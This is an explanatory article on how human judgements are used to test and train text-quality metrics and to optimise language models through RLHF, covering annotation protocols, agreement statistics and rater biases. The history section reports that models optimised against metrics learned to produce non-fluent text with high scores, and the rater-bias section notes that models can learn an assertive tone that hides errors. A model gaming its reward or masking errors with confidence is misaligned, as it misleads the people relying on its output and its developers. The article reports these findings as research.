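# How Human Judgements Are Used to Build Language Models: Testing Metrics, Training Metrics, and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

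## What human judgements are and the three jobs they do

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to an input, for example a summary of an article or an answer to a question. Developers mostly find out whether that text is good by asking people to score it, say which of two texts is better, or mark the errors. These are human judgements, and over roughly two decades people have come to use them for three jobs in building language models. Researchers use them to test whether a program that scores text automatically agrees with people. Researchers also train such programs on human judgements, so that the programs learn to predict the score a person would give. And developers use human judgements to change the language model itself, so that it writes more of what people prefer. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI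 applied to its GPT models.

The three jobs are easy to confuse because they use the same kind of human judgement. When a person clicks on the better of two summaries, that choice may be used for any of the three, and the screen may not show which.

### Why text quality needs people

Tasks such as summarizing a text or replying to a chatbot user have no single right answer. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, trace most of the difficulty of evaluation to this open-endedness, and for this reason they call human evaluation the gold standard for almost all text-generation tasks. They cite a count in which 20 of the 26 text-generation papers at one large 2018 conference included a human evaluation. Some tasks are exceptions, such as mathematics problems, where a program can largely compare the model's answer with a known one (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models are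 Metrics in a Trench Coat*).

It is hard to measure the quality of a text with a formula when there is no right answer to compare it with, because quality has several parts and a text can do well on one and badly on another. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023) describes a reanalysis of summaries from 2004 that people had rated both for their language and for how much of the source's meaning they covered. The two ratings showed almost no correlation, although summaries needed good language to achieve high coverage. A formula would have to set how much weight to give language relative to coverage, and the right weight presumably depends on who wants the summary and what for.

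People who judge texts for a study (annotators, in the usual term) face the same weighing, but they can do it case by case. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, write a human judgement as a function:

h(x, y₁, …, yₙ) → f

Human judgement can be described as a function that takes an input x and one or more outputs y and returns some feedback f, which may be a yes or no, a number, a ranking or a written comment. Using a single function is a simplification, since different people often give contradictory feedback on the same output.

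### Metrics, references and LLM judges

Human judgement is slow. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports that one year's comparison of about 30 translation systems took 266 hours of work by more than 100 people. A team that changes its model every day cannot wait for that, so it uses an automatic metric, a program that scores a text's quality without asking a person each time.

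Most older metrics measure how similar the model's output is to a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. Reiter's lecture *Automatic Evaluation* uses a wind forecast as an example. The wind falls to "10 or less by midnight" in the reference and to "4-8 by late evening" in the generated text. Turning one whole forecast into the other takes eight word-level edits, including two for the time of day and three for the wind speed. This count is transparent and easy to compute, but it does not show which differences would matter to someone taking a boat out. BLEU and ROUGE, the most popular of these metrics, count the short word sequences that the output and reference share. They have the same weakness on a larger scale. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that a handful of references cannot cover all the good texts a system might produce, so a good summary in unexpected words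 will score badly.

A reference-free metric does not use the human-written text. Translation researchers call the reference-free task quality estimation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" translated as "I don't speak Spanish!". A reference-free metric receives those two sentences and should return a low score. A reference-based metric also receives a human translation, such as "We don't speak Italian".

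Metrics also differ in whether they are trained on human scores. BLEU involves no such training. Researchers fit a trained metric to human scores so that it predicts the score of a new text. An LLM judge is a general language model that someone prompts to score or compare texts; Reiter describes the idea as just asking GPT-4 how good a text is. Setting up an LLM judge takes no human ratings, which is probably a large part of its appeal. But Reiter lists it as a mistake to adopt one on the belief that it does a great job, without measuring whether it agrees with careful human assessments.

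### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the input and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the text ends. The probability of a whole response y to an input x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

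P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Drawing tokens like this is called sampling, and it means the same model can write two different summaries of the same article. Developers can instead look for the single most probable text, but people need different responses to judge which is better, and sampling provides them.

The model first learns its probabilities from existing text, much of it from the internet, through training that makes that text as probable as possible. Fernandes and colleagues point out that such text contains noise, bias and errors, so a probable continuation may not be a good one. Researchers then use human judgements to improve the model by making responses people rate highly more likely and the others less likely. They call the language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from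 rewards. The term emphasises that training changes a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

This kind of training samples far more responses than people could read, so a reward model supplies most of the scores. The reward model learns from human preferences, and its scores are then used to train another model.

### Testing, training and optimising

The three jobs differ in what goes in, what comes out and who depends on the outcome.

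| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a metric | Human judgements of a set of texts, and the metric's scores for the same texts | A measure of how far the two agree | Researchers who must choose a metric, and readers of results that rest on it |
| Training a metric | Texts with their human scores | A program that predicts the human score of a new text | Anyone who compares systems without asking people again |
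| Optimising a model | Human judgements of a model's responses, often as preferences between them | A changed language model | The people who use the model |

An invented example shows the difference. Four summaries, A to D, cover the same article. Several people score each one from 0 to 100, and an automatic metric scores them on its own scale.

| Summary | Mean human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
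| A | 90 | 0.80 |
| B | 70 | 0.85 |
| C | 60 | 0.50 |
| D | 30 | 0.40 |

The metric wrongly ranks B above A but orders every other pair as people do. Someone testing the metric would compare the two columns of scores. Someone training a new metric would discard the right-hand column and fit a program to reproduce the human scores from the texts. Someone optimising a model needs only the human preferences, such as A over B, and would use them to make summaries like A more probable. If they optimised for the metric's scores instead to save effort, training would favour summaries like B. A metric that orders nearly every pair correctly can still be wrong about which summary is best, and optimisation pushes the model towards the summaries the metric scores highest.

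Optimising a model usually involves building a reward model, which closely resembles training a metric. Gehrmann describes metrics and reward models as near twins because both take in generated text and score its quality, but he sees reward models as broader. A metric tends to cover one task or one aspect of quality, whereas a reward model for a chat assistant has to score responses to almost any request, including whether the assistant was right to refuse, which depends on the policies of the company that built it. The scores are also used differently. An error in a metric's score misleads whoever reads the table it normally goes into, while a reward model's score goes back into training, so an undeservedly high score makes the language model more likely to produce similar text.

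In practice the jobs overlap, which can distort the results. In August 2025 the organisers of the main yearly comparison of translation systems published an early ranking by automatic metrics, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their candidate translations, for instance by keeping the one that a quality-estimation metric scores highest. Such systems have already optimised their output for a score similar to the one used to rank them. The organisers left the official ranking to human evaluation, which they regard as more reliable.

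One project can also use human judgements for all three jobs. *AutoMetrics* (2025) built metrics from only about 80 human-labelled examples, measured their correlation with human ratings, and then used one to optimise a system on Tau-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. This improved the system at least as much as using a reward that a program could verify. The paper also warns that a metric built with a lot of synthetic data from few sources can reflect quirks of the dataset, and recommends that domain experts remove such metrics.

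### A short history

When BLEU appeared in 2002, its inventors justified it by showing that its scores tracked people's ratings of translations. Developers of later metrics did the same, and the comparison soon became a yearly event. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, measured how well automatic metrics correlated with human judgements at the 2007 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, now the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They explicitly treated the manual evaluation as primary and used it to validate the metrics, which they considered an imperfect substitute. According to the call for the workshop's *Shared Task* (2008), metric developers received every system's translations along with the references, and sent back their rankings by early April. The organisers calculated the correlations once the human evaluation was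 complete, so entrants could not fit their metrics to the human judgements.

Metric developers began to reuse the human judgements collected in each competition. The 2008 call included development data made from the previous year's human rankings. A year later, WMT offered entrants the 2008 judgements for tuning the free parameters of their metrics. Tuning a few parameters is a modest form of training, not far from learning a whole metric from human scores. Gehrmann and colleagues mention an early example of such a learned metric, CLASSY, which scored summaries by logistic regression in 2012. Later metrics started from pretrained language models and used many more ratings. COMET-22, a widely used translation metric, learned from ratings collected in the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019 and from one other dataset.

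The competition still works this way. WMT (2026) takes its ground truth from new human annotations, directs entrants to labelled data from earlier years, and plans to run general language models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash as baselines.

Optimisation against scores also began with metrics. Developers trained models to predict the next word of a reference but evaluated them with metrics such as BLEU. From about 2016, several groups tried to remove this mismatch by using the metric as the reward in reinforcement learning. Scores rose, but people judged the output to be worse, as *SLiC-HF* (2023) recounts. Gehrmann describes models that learned to produce non-fluent text with high scores. Some researchers responded with metrics that compare meaning rather than words, which reduced the problem considerably. Others collected human judgements to train a reward model.

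That second approach came from outside text generation. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF for game playing and robotics, and in 2018 Leike and colleagues proposed reward models as a general way to capture what people want from a system. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 asked people to rank alternative summaries from the model they were trying to improve. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did the same with responses to many kinds of instructions to produce InstructGPT.

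The two lines of work paid each other little attention. Gehrmann notes that the InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation and does not evaluate its reward model. He also analysed papers from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total. A few projects drew on both. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, came out in 2020 and was entered in the WMT metrics competition that year. In 2021 another group tried it as a reward model.

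## How judgements are collected and how far people agree

Anyone collecting human judgements has to decide what annotators will look at and what kind of answer they will give. Scores, comparisons and marked errors differ in how long they take, what information they record and how readily people agree.

### Scores, comparisons and marked errors

In direct assessment (DA), a method from translation research, an annotator reads a source text and one translation and gives the translation a score, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers can easily average these scores or train a metric on them, but annotators find them harder to give. Fernandes and colleagues say that reducing a complex text to one number is an ill-defined task, which makes the scores subjective and variable, and that the scores may not separate texts of similar quality.

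Instead of scoring texts on a scale, annotators can pick the better of two or put several in order, which tends to be easier. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices. However, a ranking records only the order. The four summaries in the invented example rank A, B, C, D, but this doesn't show that D is 30 points behind C while C is only 10 behind B. The ranking could also be the same if all four summaries were terrible.

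Ranking also becomes awkward when there are too many systems to show at once. A system shown beside strong competitors will lose more often than an equally good one shown beside weak ones. Researchers correct for this with statistical models such as the Bradley-Terry model (explained in a later section). Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) object in *Contrastive ESA* that the resulting ability scores are harder to interpret than a plain average.

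Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard protocol for evaluating translations, records what is wrong with a text, which a score or ranking alone does not. Professional translators mark each faulty span and assign it a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A program, rather than the translators, then calculates an overall score from these errors, typically subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

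Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler version. Annotators mark the same kind of spans as minor or major, without assigning categories, and then score the text from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect this score to be more robust than DA because annotators choose it just after highlighting the errors. Researchers then rank systems by these scores, generally without using the marked spans.

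A short faulty translation from Fernandes and colleagues shows how the two protocols work. The Portuguese sentence "A melhor comida do mundo é a portuguesa" means that the best food in the world is Portuguese. The translation reads "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." An MQM annotator marks "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error:

MQM score = −5 − 1 = −6

An ESA annotator marks the same two words, without categories, and then picks a number. The guidance for WMT25, the 2025 competition, described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect, according to Lavie and colleagues. An annotator who thinks that reversing the meaning ruins the sentence might give 10, and one who gives credit for the rest might give 35. Both would have produced the same MQM score. A translation that keeps the meaning but has six minor errors also loses 6 points under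 MQM, though most readers would presumably prefer it. ESA annotators weigh the errors themselves each time instead of relying on weights that MQM's designers set in advance.

MQM takes longer than ESA. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, cite median times from earlier studies of 49 seconds per segment for MQM and 34 for ESA. They also object that some of the 36 subcategories in MQM's core version, which are grouped into 8 categories, overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", so annotators have to make arbitrary choices.

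Evidence suggests that annotators do choose differently. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation of the same translations from 2023. They measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when all the errors marked by two annotators match and 0 when none do. F1 was 0.51 when any overlap between two marked spans counted as a match. When the category had to match too, it was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.18 for grammar and 0.00 for register. A developer may still want the categories to see what to fix, but ESA seems to lose little by leaving them out when ranking systems. The WMT25 organisers used ESA for 14 of their 16 language pairs.

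### Contrastive ESA

In ordinary ESA, an annotator scores one translation at a time. Zouhar and colleagues propose contrastive ESA (cESA), in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side, marks the errors in each, and scores each separately. This is meant to let annotators compare translations while still giving each a score that can be interpreted on its own. Annotators read the source once for several translations, and noticing an error in one may help them spot the same error in another.

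The scale also changes, with scores in steps of 5 and a description for each band. A score of 85 to 100 means the translation conveys the full meaning in perfectly natural language, while 0 to 20 means it is unusable without complete retranslation.

In a small trial, Zouhar and colleagues tested these changes separately by having professional translators annotate English–Japanese translations from WMT25. They compared ordinary ESA with cESA showing a single translation, so only the guidelines, tutorial and scale differed. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points with ESA to 13.4 with cESA. Annotators using cESA took longer, 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, and marked more errors.

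The larger trial varied the number of translations on the screen from one to four.

| Translations shown together | Seconds per segment | Gap between two annotators (points) | Gap when one annotator repeats (points) | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing annotators three translations at a time worked best overall, taking 31% less time than showing one and giving the smallest gap between annotators. But the annotators also marked fewer errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing several translations helps people notice mistakes. Some of the time saved may come from marking fewer errors. The number of translations shown also affected the ranking. A professional human translation came fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation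 at a time and third when they saw three or four.

Showing texts together could introduce its own biases. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's position on the screen had hardly any effect. However, a translation scored slightly but consistently lower next to a stronger one. They consider this effect negligible when systems are ranked, and varying which systems appear together should spread it fairly evenly across them.

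WMT adopted cESA for its 2026 human annotations. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the released data, counts 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. Only 19.2% of segment-system pairs have more than one annotation, whereas in 2025 the organisers collected two for every ESA segment. A smaller share of the 2026 data can therefore be used to measure how far annotators agree.

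### The people who judge

Annotators range from professional translators to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and often have no relevant training. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters for translation. Professional translators, who could see the whole document, used MQM to annotate the output of top systems from the 2020 competition. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, while the crowd workers had not.

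Untrained judges do even worse when asked whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested them on stories, news articles and recipes. When the machine was GPT-3, the answers were no better than guessing. Detailed instructions or worked examples raised accuracy to 55% at most.

Popov and colleagues looked at skill and time. They re-annotated English–Russian translations from 2024: a human translation and the output of seven strong systems. Thirteen professional linguists used a new protocol, RATE, which has five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A larger in-house group used ESA. Its members had verified English proficiency but did not need a translation degree.

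| Annotators | Median minutes per segment | Errors per segment | Groups of systems they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT annotators, ESA | 0.57 | 0.65 | 2 |
| In-house annotators, ESA | 2.46 | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional linguists, RATE | 6.31 | 4.66 | 7 |

The last column counts groups of systems with statistically different scores on the 0–100 scale. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol, since the first two rows share a protocol and still differ greatly. That is plausible, but the in-house group also had extra examples in their guidelines and saw all eight translations together, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the annotators. Marking more errors also does not prove that the annotators were right, because a strict annotator can mark things that others would reasonably accept.

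In every group of annotators, some cause problems because they are careless or stricter than others. Organisers used to include attention checks, such as deliberately damaged texts that a careful reader should score low. The WMT25 organisers dropped these checks because of their cost and low reliability. Instead, all annotators for a language completed the same control task once, among their ordinary work. Because they all scored the same texts, the organisers could see who was unusually harsh and whose scores were barely related to everyone else's.

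The usual correction for harshness is the z-score. Suppose the mean scores of the four summaries came from two people. One gave 100, 80, 70 and 40, and the other gave 80, 60, 50 and 20. For each score s by a rater, the researcher calculates

z = (s − m) / d

where m is that rater's own average and d is the standard deviation of that rater's scores, which measures how widely they spread. The averages are 72.5 and 52.5, and the standard deviation is 25 for both. Both raters therefore end up with 1.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −1.3, and the difference in harshness disappears.

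This only works if the raters saw texts of about the same quality. If the second person had received four worse summaries, the correction would have removed a real difference. Z-scores also don't show whether a text is good, only how it compares with the others the same person scored.

### How far annotators agree

Inter-annotator agreement is how much people agree when they judge the same texts independently. For choices between two texts, researchers often report the percentage of cases in which two people choose the same one. For scores, one common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when plotting one person's scores against the other's gives a rising straight line. Adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change the correlation, so it is 1 for the two raters above, although their scores differ by 20 points on every summary.

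Krippendorff's alpha does count such differences:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between scores for the same text, which is 20² = 400 in the example. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores, whichever texts they belong to, which is 1,300. So α = 1 − 400/1,300 ≈ 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that scores for the same text are no closer than scores drawn at random.

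Almaghout and colleagues use 0.667 as the threshold for tentative agreement. Agreement on the 2023 MQM scores fell well below it for both language pairs they studied. Annotators agreed less on minor errors (F1 of 0.33) than on major ones (0.45), and least on which segments had no errors (0.10). Most segments were long, and annotators can easily disagree about whether a slightly odd phrase is an error in a nearly perfect text of several paragraphs. This disagreement matters more as systems improve, because they then differ mostly in their minor errors.

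The WMT25 data show how much agreement varies. Kocmi and colleagues report the correlation between annotators' scores on the control tasks. Lavie and colleagues compared the two independent ESA annotations of the competition texts and calculated F1 over the characters marked as errors, giving half credit where the annotators chose different severities.

| Translation from English into | Annotators | Correlation of scores | Overlap of marked errors (F1, %) |
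|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 78 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 57 |
| Serbian | 4 | 0.57 | 60 |
| Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 26 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 12 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 12 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 93 |

Agreement also depends on how widely the translations vary in quality, so these figures are not a reliable ranking of the annotators. In the Egyptian Arabic task, many systems answered in Modern Standard Arabic, and nine of the 19 entries in the ranking, which includes the human translation, averaged below 4 points out of 100. Two people can easily tell such failures from good translations, so their scores correlate more strongly. In Chinese, every entry averaged between 70 and 89, so annotators had to agree on much finer differences.

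Maasai has the highest overlap of errors but the lowest correlation of scores. Annotators often marked the whole segment as wrong, so the errors they marked overlapped almost completely. Even the best system averaged only 9.8 points, so the correlation probably depends on small differences near the bottom of the scale that matter little.

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither annotation speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement across languages. This fits with Popov and colleagues' results if extra time helps people find more errors, but not necessarily the same ones.

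People also agree moderately often when they compare chatbot responses. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A separate group, whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had given only the first group a screening test, so the test does not seem to have increased agreement.

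These figures limit how well any metric can appear to do. Imagine that every pair of responses has one that most labellers prefer, and that each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers agree when both pick it or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, which gives p ≈ 0.84

A metric that always picked the preferred response would therefore match a single labeller only 84% of the time. This figure is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty. Still, a metric that scores 80% on such data may be much closer to the best possible result than it sounds.

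Something similar holds for scores. If two annotators' scores correlate at r, and their errors are independent, a metric that predicted what annotators would give on average would correlate with one annotator's scores at √r. For English–Chinese, with r = 0.23, that is only 0.48. Averaging more annotators raises the ceiling, because their individual errors partly cancel. With n annotators per text it becomes

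√(n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r))

which gives 0.61 for two annotators and 0.87 for ten. The same cancelling makes averages over hundreds of texts per system much steadier than the score of any single text.

### What sways raters besides quality

Averaging people's judgements reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. If most annotators prefer confident-sounding answers, they will agree with one another, and a metric that scores such answers highly will look accurate.

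*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall score that crowd workers gave to language-model responses. Other crowd workers checked the same responses for the errors. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less, although someone relying on the answer might care about them most.

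They also instructed models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the crowd workers' error markings with their own, more careful annotations. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the response sounded assertive. Tone misled people even when they were only looking for mistakes, so asking a separate question about accuracy does not fully solve the problem. A model trained on these judgements can learn the assertive tone along with the content.

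Length influences judgements in a similar way, but this is harder to call a bias. The summarisation model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences wrote longer summaries than those it was compared with. After they controlled for length, people's preference for its summaries over human-written ones fell by roughly 5 percentage points, to around 65%. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so some of the preference for length may be sensible.

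Fluent writing can also hide weak content. The untrained judges in Clark and colleagues' study often gave reasons that had more to do with a text's form, such as its grammar or style, than with its content. Once machines write fluently, these features no longer separate good texts from bad ones.

Professional translators can have the opposite bias. Popov and colleagues argue that MQM and ESA favour accuracy over fluency. In their own data, which scores the two separately, the best systems may have become more accurate than the human translation while remaining less fluent, a difference that a single score would hide. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues worry that this may be because annotators who look for errors reward a translation that has none, even if it has lost the author's voice.

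### When people want different things

Some disagreement is not a mistake by anyone. It helps to split the score that person i gives to text j into four parts:

score = qⱼ + bᵢ + dᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here qⱼ is what people on average think of the text, bᵢ is how lenient the person is, dᵢⱼ is how far this person's wishes for such a text differ from the average, and eᵢⱼ is an error the person might not repeat. Control tasks and z-scores deal with bᵢ. Averaging many people's judgements shrinks eᵢⱼ, but it also shrinks dᵢⱼ, which contains information about what each person wants.

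Asking the same person twice helps separate slips from lasting preferences, because preferences mostly stay the same while slips change. In the large cESA trial, annotators who saw one translation at a time differed from their own earlier scores by 9.7 points on average and from another annotator's by 20.0. Slips alone would probably make the two gaps similar, so much of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences between people. How much of it is leniency and how much is a different idea of a good translation cannot be determined from these figures.

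Averaging scores can hide a disagreement between annotators, as a case from WMT25 shows. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, and readers switch between them easily. The task called for Cyrillic, but some systems wrote in Latin. Annotators marked every word of some of these translations as an error, and Kocmi and colleagues found that the scores for them ranged from 90 to 10. Averaging a 90 and a 10 gives 50, which suggests a mediocre translation, though neither annotator may have thought it was mediocre. One might have found it good and overlooked the alphabet, while the other rejected it for the alphabet alone. Organisers can settle such disagreements with a clearer instruction.

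Instructions to labellers cannot settle what people should want from a chatbot. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a cautious one. This split could arise because everyone found the choice close, or because two groups hold firm and opposite views. In the second case, a model that always gives the blunt answer will disappoint the same 40% of people every time.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know who gave which judgement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and surveyed them about their background and how they wanted language models to behave. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often on topics where people's values differ, and scored the responses. Because the dataset links each score to the person's survey answers, researchers can study the disagreement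 directly instead of treating it as noise.

Kirk and colleagues found that people from different groups raised different topics and preferred different models, so a developer who recruits different raters may find that a different model ranks first. Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the estimate of that pool's average more precise, but that average may not reflect the preferences of people outside it.

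## How to measure a metric's agreement with people

To measure how closely a metric's scores agree with people's, researchers must decide whether to compare single texts or whole systems, which texts to compare with each other, and what to do when two texts get the same score. These decisions can change which metric looks best.

### The study behind BLEU

In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM wanted to show that BLEU could substitute for human ratings. They collected five English translations of a set of Chinese news sentences, three from commercial translation systems and two from human translators. Twenty people rated the translations of 50 of these sentences on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ten were native English speakers, who judged only how readable and fluent the English was. The other ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States.

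The IBM group then compared each system's average rating with its BLEU score. The correlation was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Each correlation was calculated from only five points, and two of the five "systems" were people, who translated far better than the three machines. A metric that scored the two people well above the machines would also have had a high correlation, almost regardless of how it ordered the machines.

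Validation studies still follow the same steps on a larger scale. For WMT25, Lavie and colleagues used the output of around 20 translation systems for each language pair. The organisers picked source texts that a program had predicted would be hard to translate. People then scored only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, because near-identical translations are little use for testing a metric. The organisers tested 48 metrics and LLM judges in total, calculating how closely each one agreed with people and whether the differences between them could be due to chance. Choosing texts this way gets more information from each hour of annotation, but a metric's agreement with people might differ on easier, more ordinary texts.

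### Pearson, Kendall and pairwise accuracy

The Pearson correlation r compares how far each text lies above or below the average on the two scales. With h for the human scores, m for the metric scores and a bar for an average:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

In the four-summary example, the average human score is 62.5 and the average metric score is 0.6375.

| Summary | Human score minus average | Metric score minus average | Product |
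|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27.5 | 0.1625 | 4.47 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.2125 | 1.59 |
| C | −2.5 | −0.1375 | 0.34 |
| D | −32.5 | −0.2375 | 7.72 |

The products add up to about 14.1. The squared human differences add up to 1,875 and the squared metric differences to 0.147, so

r = 14.1 / √(1,875 × 0.147) ≈ 0.85

More than half of the 14.1 comes from D, the one bad summary.

Kendall's tau (τ) uses only the order. Four summaries make six pairs. If R is the number of pairs the metric puts in the right order and W the number it gets wrong, then

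τ = (R − W) / (R + W) = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order:

accuracy = R / (R + W) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Without ties, τ equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so the two measures rank metrics identically. Guessing would score 0 on τ and 0.5 on accuracy.

Unlike τ and accuracy, Pearson takes the size of differences into account. If the metric had given D a score of 0.49 instead of 0.40, τ and accuracy would stay the same, although the metric would barely separate D from C. But a metric that orders every text correctly can still have a mediocre Pearson correlation if its scores bunch up at one end of the scale. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) therefore advises reporting both kinds of measure when both the order and the size of differences matter.

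### Single texts and whole systems

Researchers measure segment-level agreement by comparing the metric's scores with human scores for individual texts. For system-level agreement, they usually average each system's scores over all its texts, then compare the averages.

A metric can do well at system level and badly at segment level because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose every translation by system X is 3 points better than system Y's translation of the same text, and the metric's error on each translation is random with a standard deviation of 15 points. On any one text, the metric will score X's translation higher only about 56% of the time. If its scores are averaged over 500 texts, X will have the higher average about 99.9% of the time.

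Averaging doesn't cancel an error that always favours the same system. If the metric gives Y 5 extra points on every text, perhaps because it rewards Y's style, it will rank Y first however many texts the researchers add. It could still do reasonably well at segment level if most translations differ by much more than 5 points.

A metric can rank very differently at the two levels. In WMT25, GPT-4.1 shared first place at system level but came only 18th at segment level. Such a metric is still good enough for choosing between two systems. But picking the best of several candidate translations, or using scores in training, requires a metric that works on single texts.

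### Comparing texts for the same source

At segment level, researchers also have to decide which texts to compare. Suppose the four systems that wrote summaries A to D also summarise a second, much easier article.

| System that wrote | Human score, article 1 | Metric score, article 1 | Human score, article 2 | Metric score, article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.80 | 100 | 0.90 |
| B | 70 | 0.85 | 100 | 0.91 |
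| C | 60 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.92 |
| D | 30 | 0.40 | 99 | 0.93 |

Pooling all eight summaries gives a Pearson correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the first article alone. Most of the increase comes from the metric giving higher scores to summaries of the easier article, as people did, which doesn't help anyone choose between summaries of the same article.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) shows how misleading pooling can be on real data, using the metrics from WMT's 2024 competition for English–German translation. As a check, the organisers included a "sentinel" metric that scores a translation from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a source the same score, so it can't be used to tell which is better. Its pooled scores still had a correlation of 0.26 with human scores, because it had learned which sources tend to get bad translations. It came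 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of BLEU at 0.15.

Grouping by item avoids this problem. Researchers calculate the agreement separately for each source, over the different systems' outputs, and then average the results. The sentinel's correlation then falls to 0.

But each group is small, often fewer than 30 texts, and small groups can produce odd results. For the second article above, the correlation is −0.77 because the one summary that people rated a point lower has the highest metric score. Averaging this with 0.85 gives 0.04, which suggests that the metric is worthless. Yet the one-point difference could easily disappear if someone else rated the summaries.

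### Ties and tie calibration

Three of the four summaries of the second article have the same human score. Ties like this have become common as systems have improved. In the 2022 English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues studied, annotators gave both translations the same MQM score in 53% of pairs, mostly because neither contained an error. Metric-X, a trained metric that returns decimal scores, gave ties in 0.7% of pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, gave ties in 69.6%.

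A metric's measured agreement with people can depend on how the researcher counts ties. For several years WMT used a version of τ that skipped pairs with tied human scores and counted a tie in the metric's scores as a mistake, so a metric could never gain from predicting a tie. Breaking all its ties at random would have raised the τ of one metric, MaTESe, from −0.459 to about 0.15.

A later version, τ_b, had a different problem because it is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a source the same score. WMT left such sources out of the average, so a metric could improve its result by giving tied scores on the sources that were hardest for it to score. MaTESe scored higher than Metric-X on τ_b, 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sources, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 sources, Metric-X scored 0.296.

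Deutsch and colleagues propose an accuracy that treats a correctly predicted tie as a correct answer:

acc_eq = (R + Tₕₘ) / (R + W + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

Here Tₕₘ is the number of pairs tied in both the human and the metric scores, Tₕ is the number tied only in the human scores, and Tₘ is the number tied only in the metric scores. An example from their paper shows the difference this makes. Its numbers can be read as penalty points for six translations of one source, which make 15 pairs.

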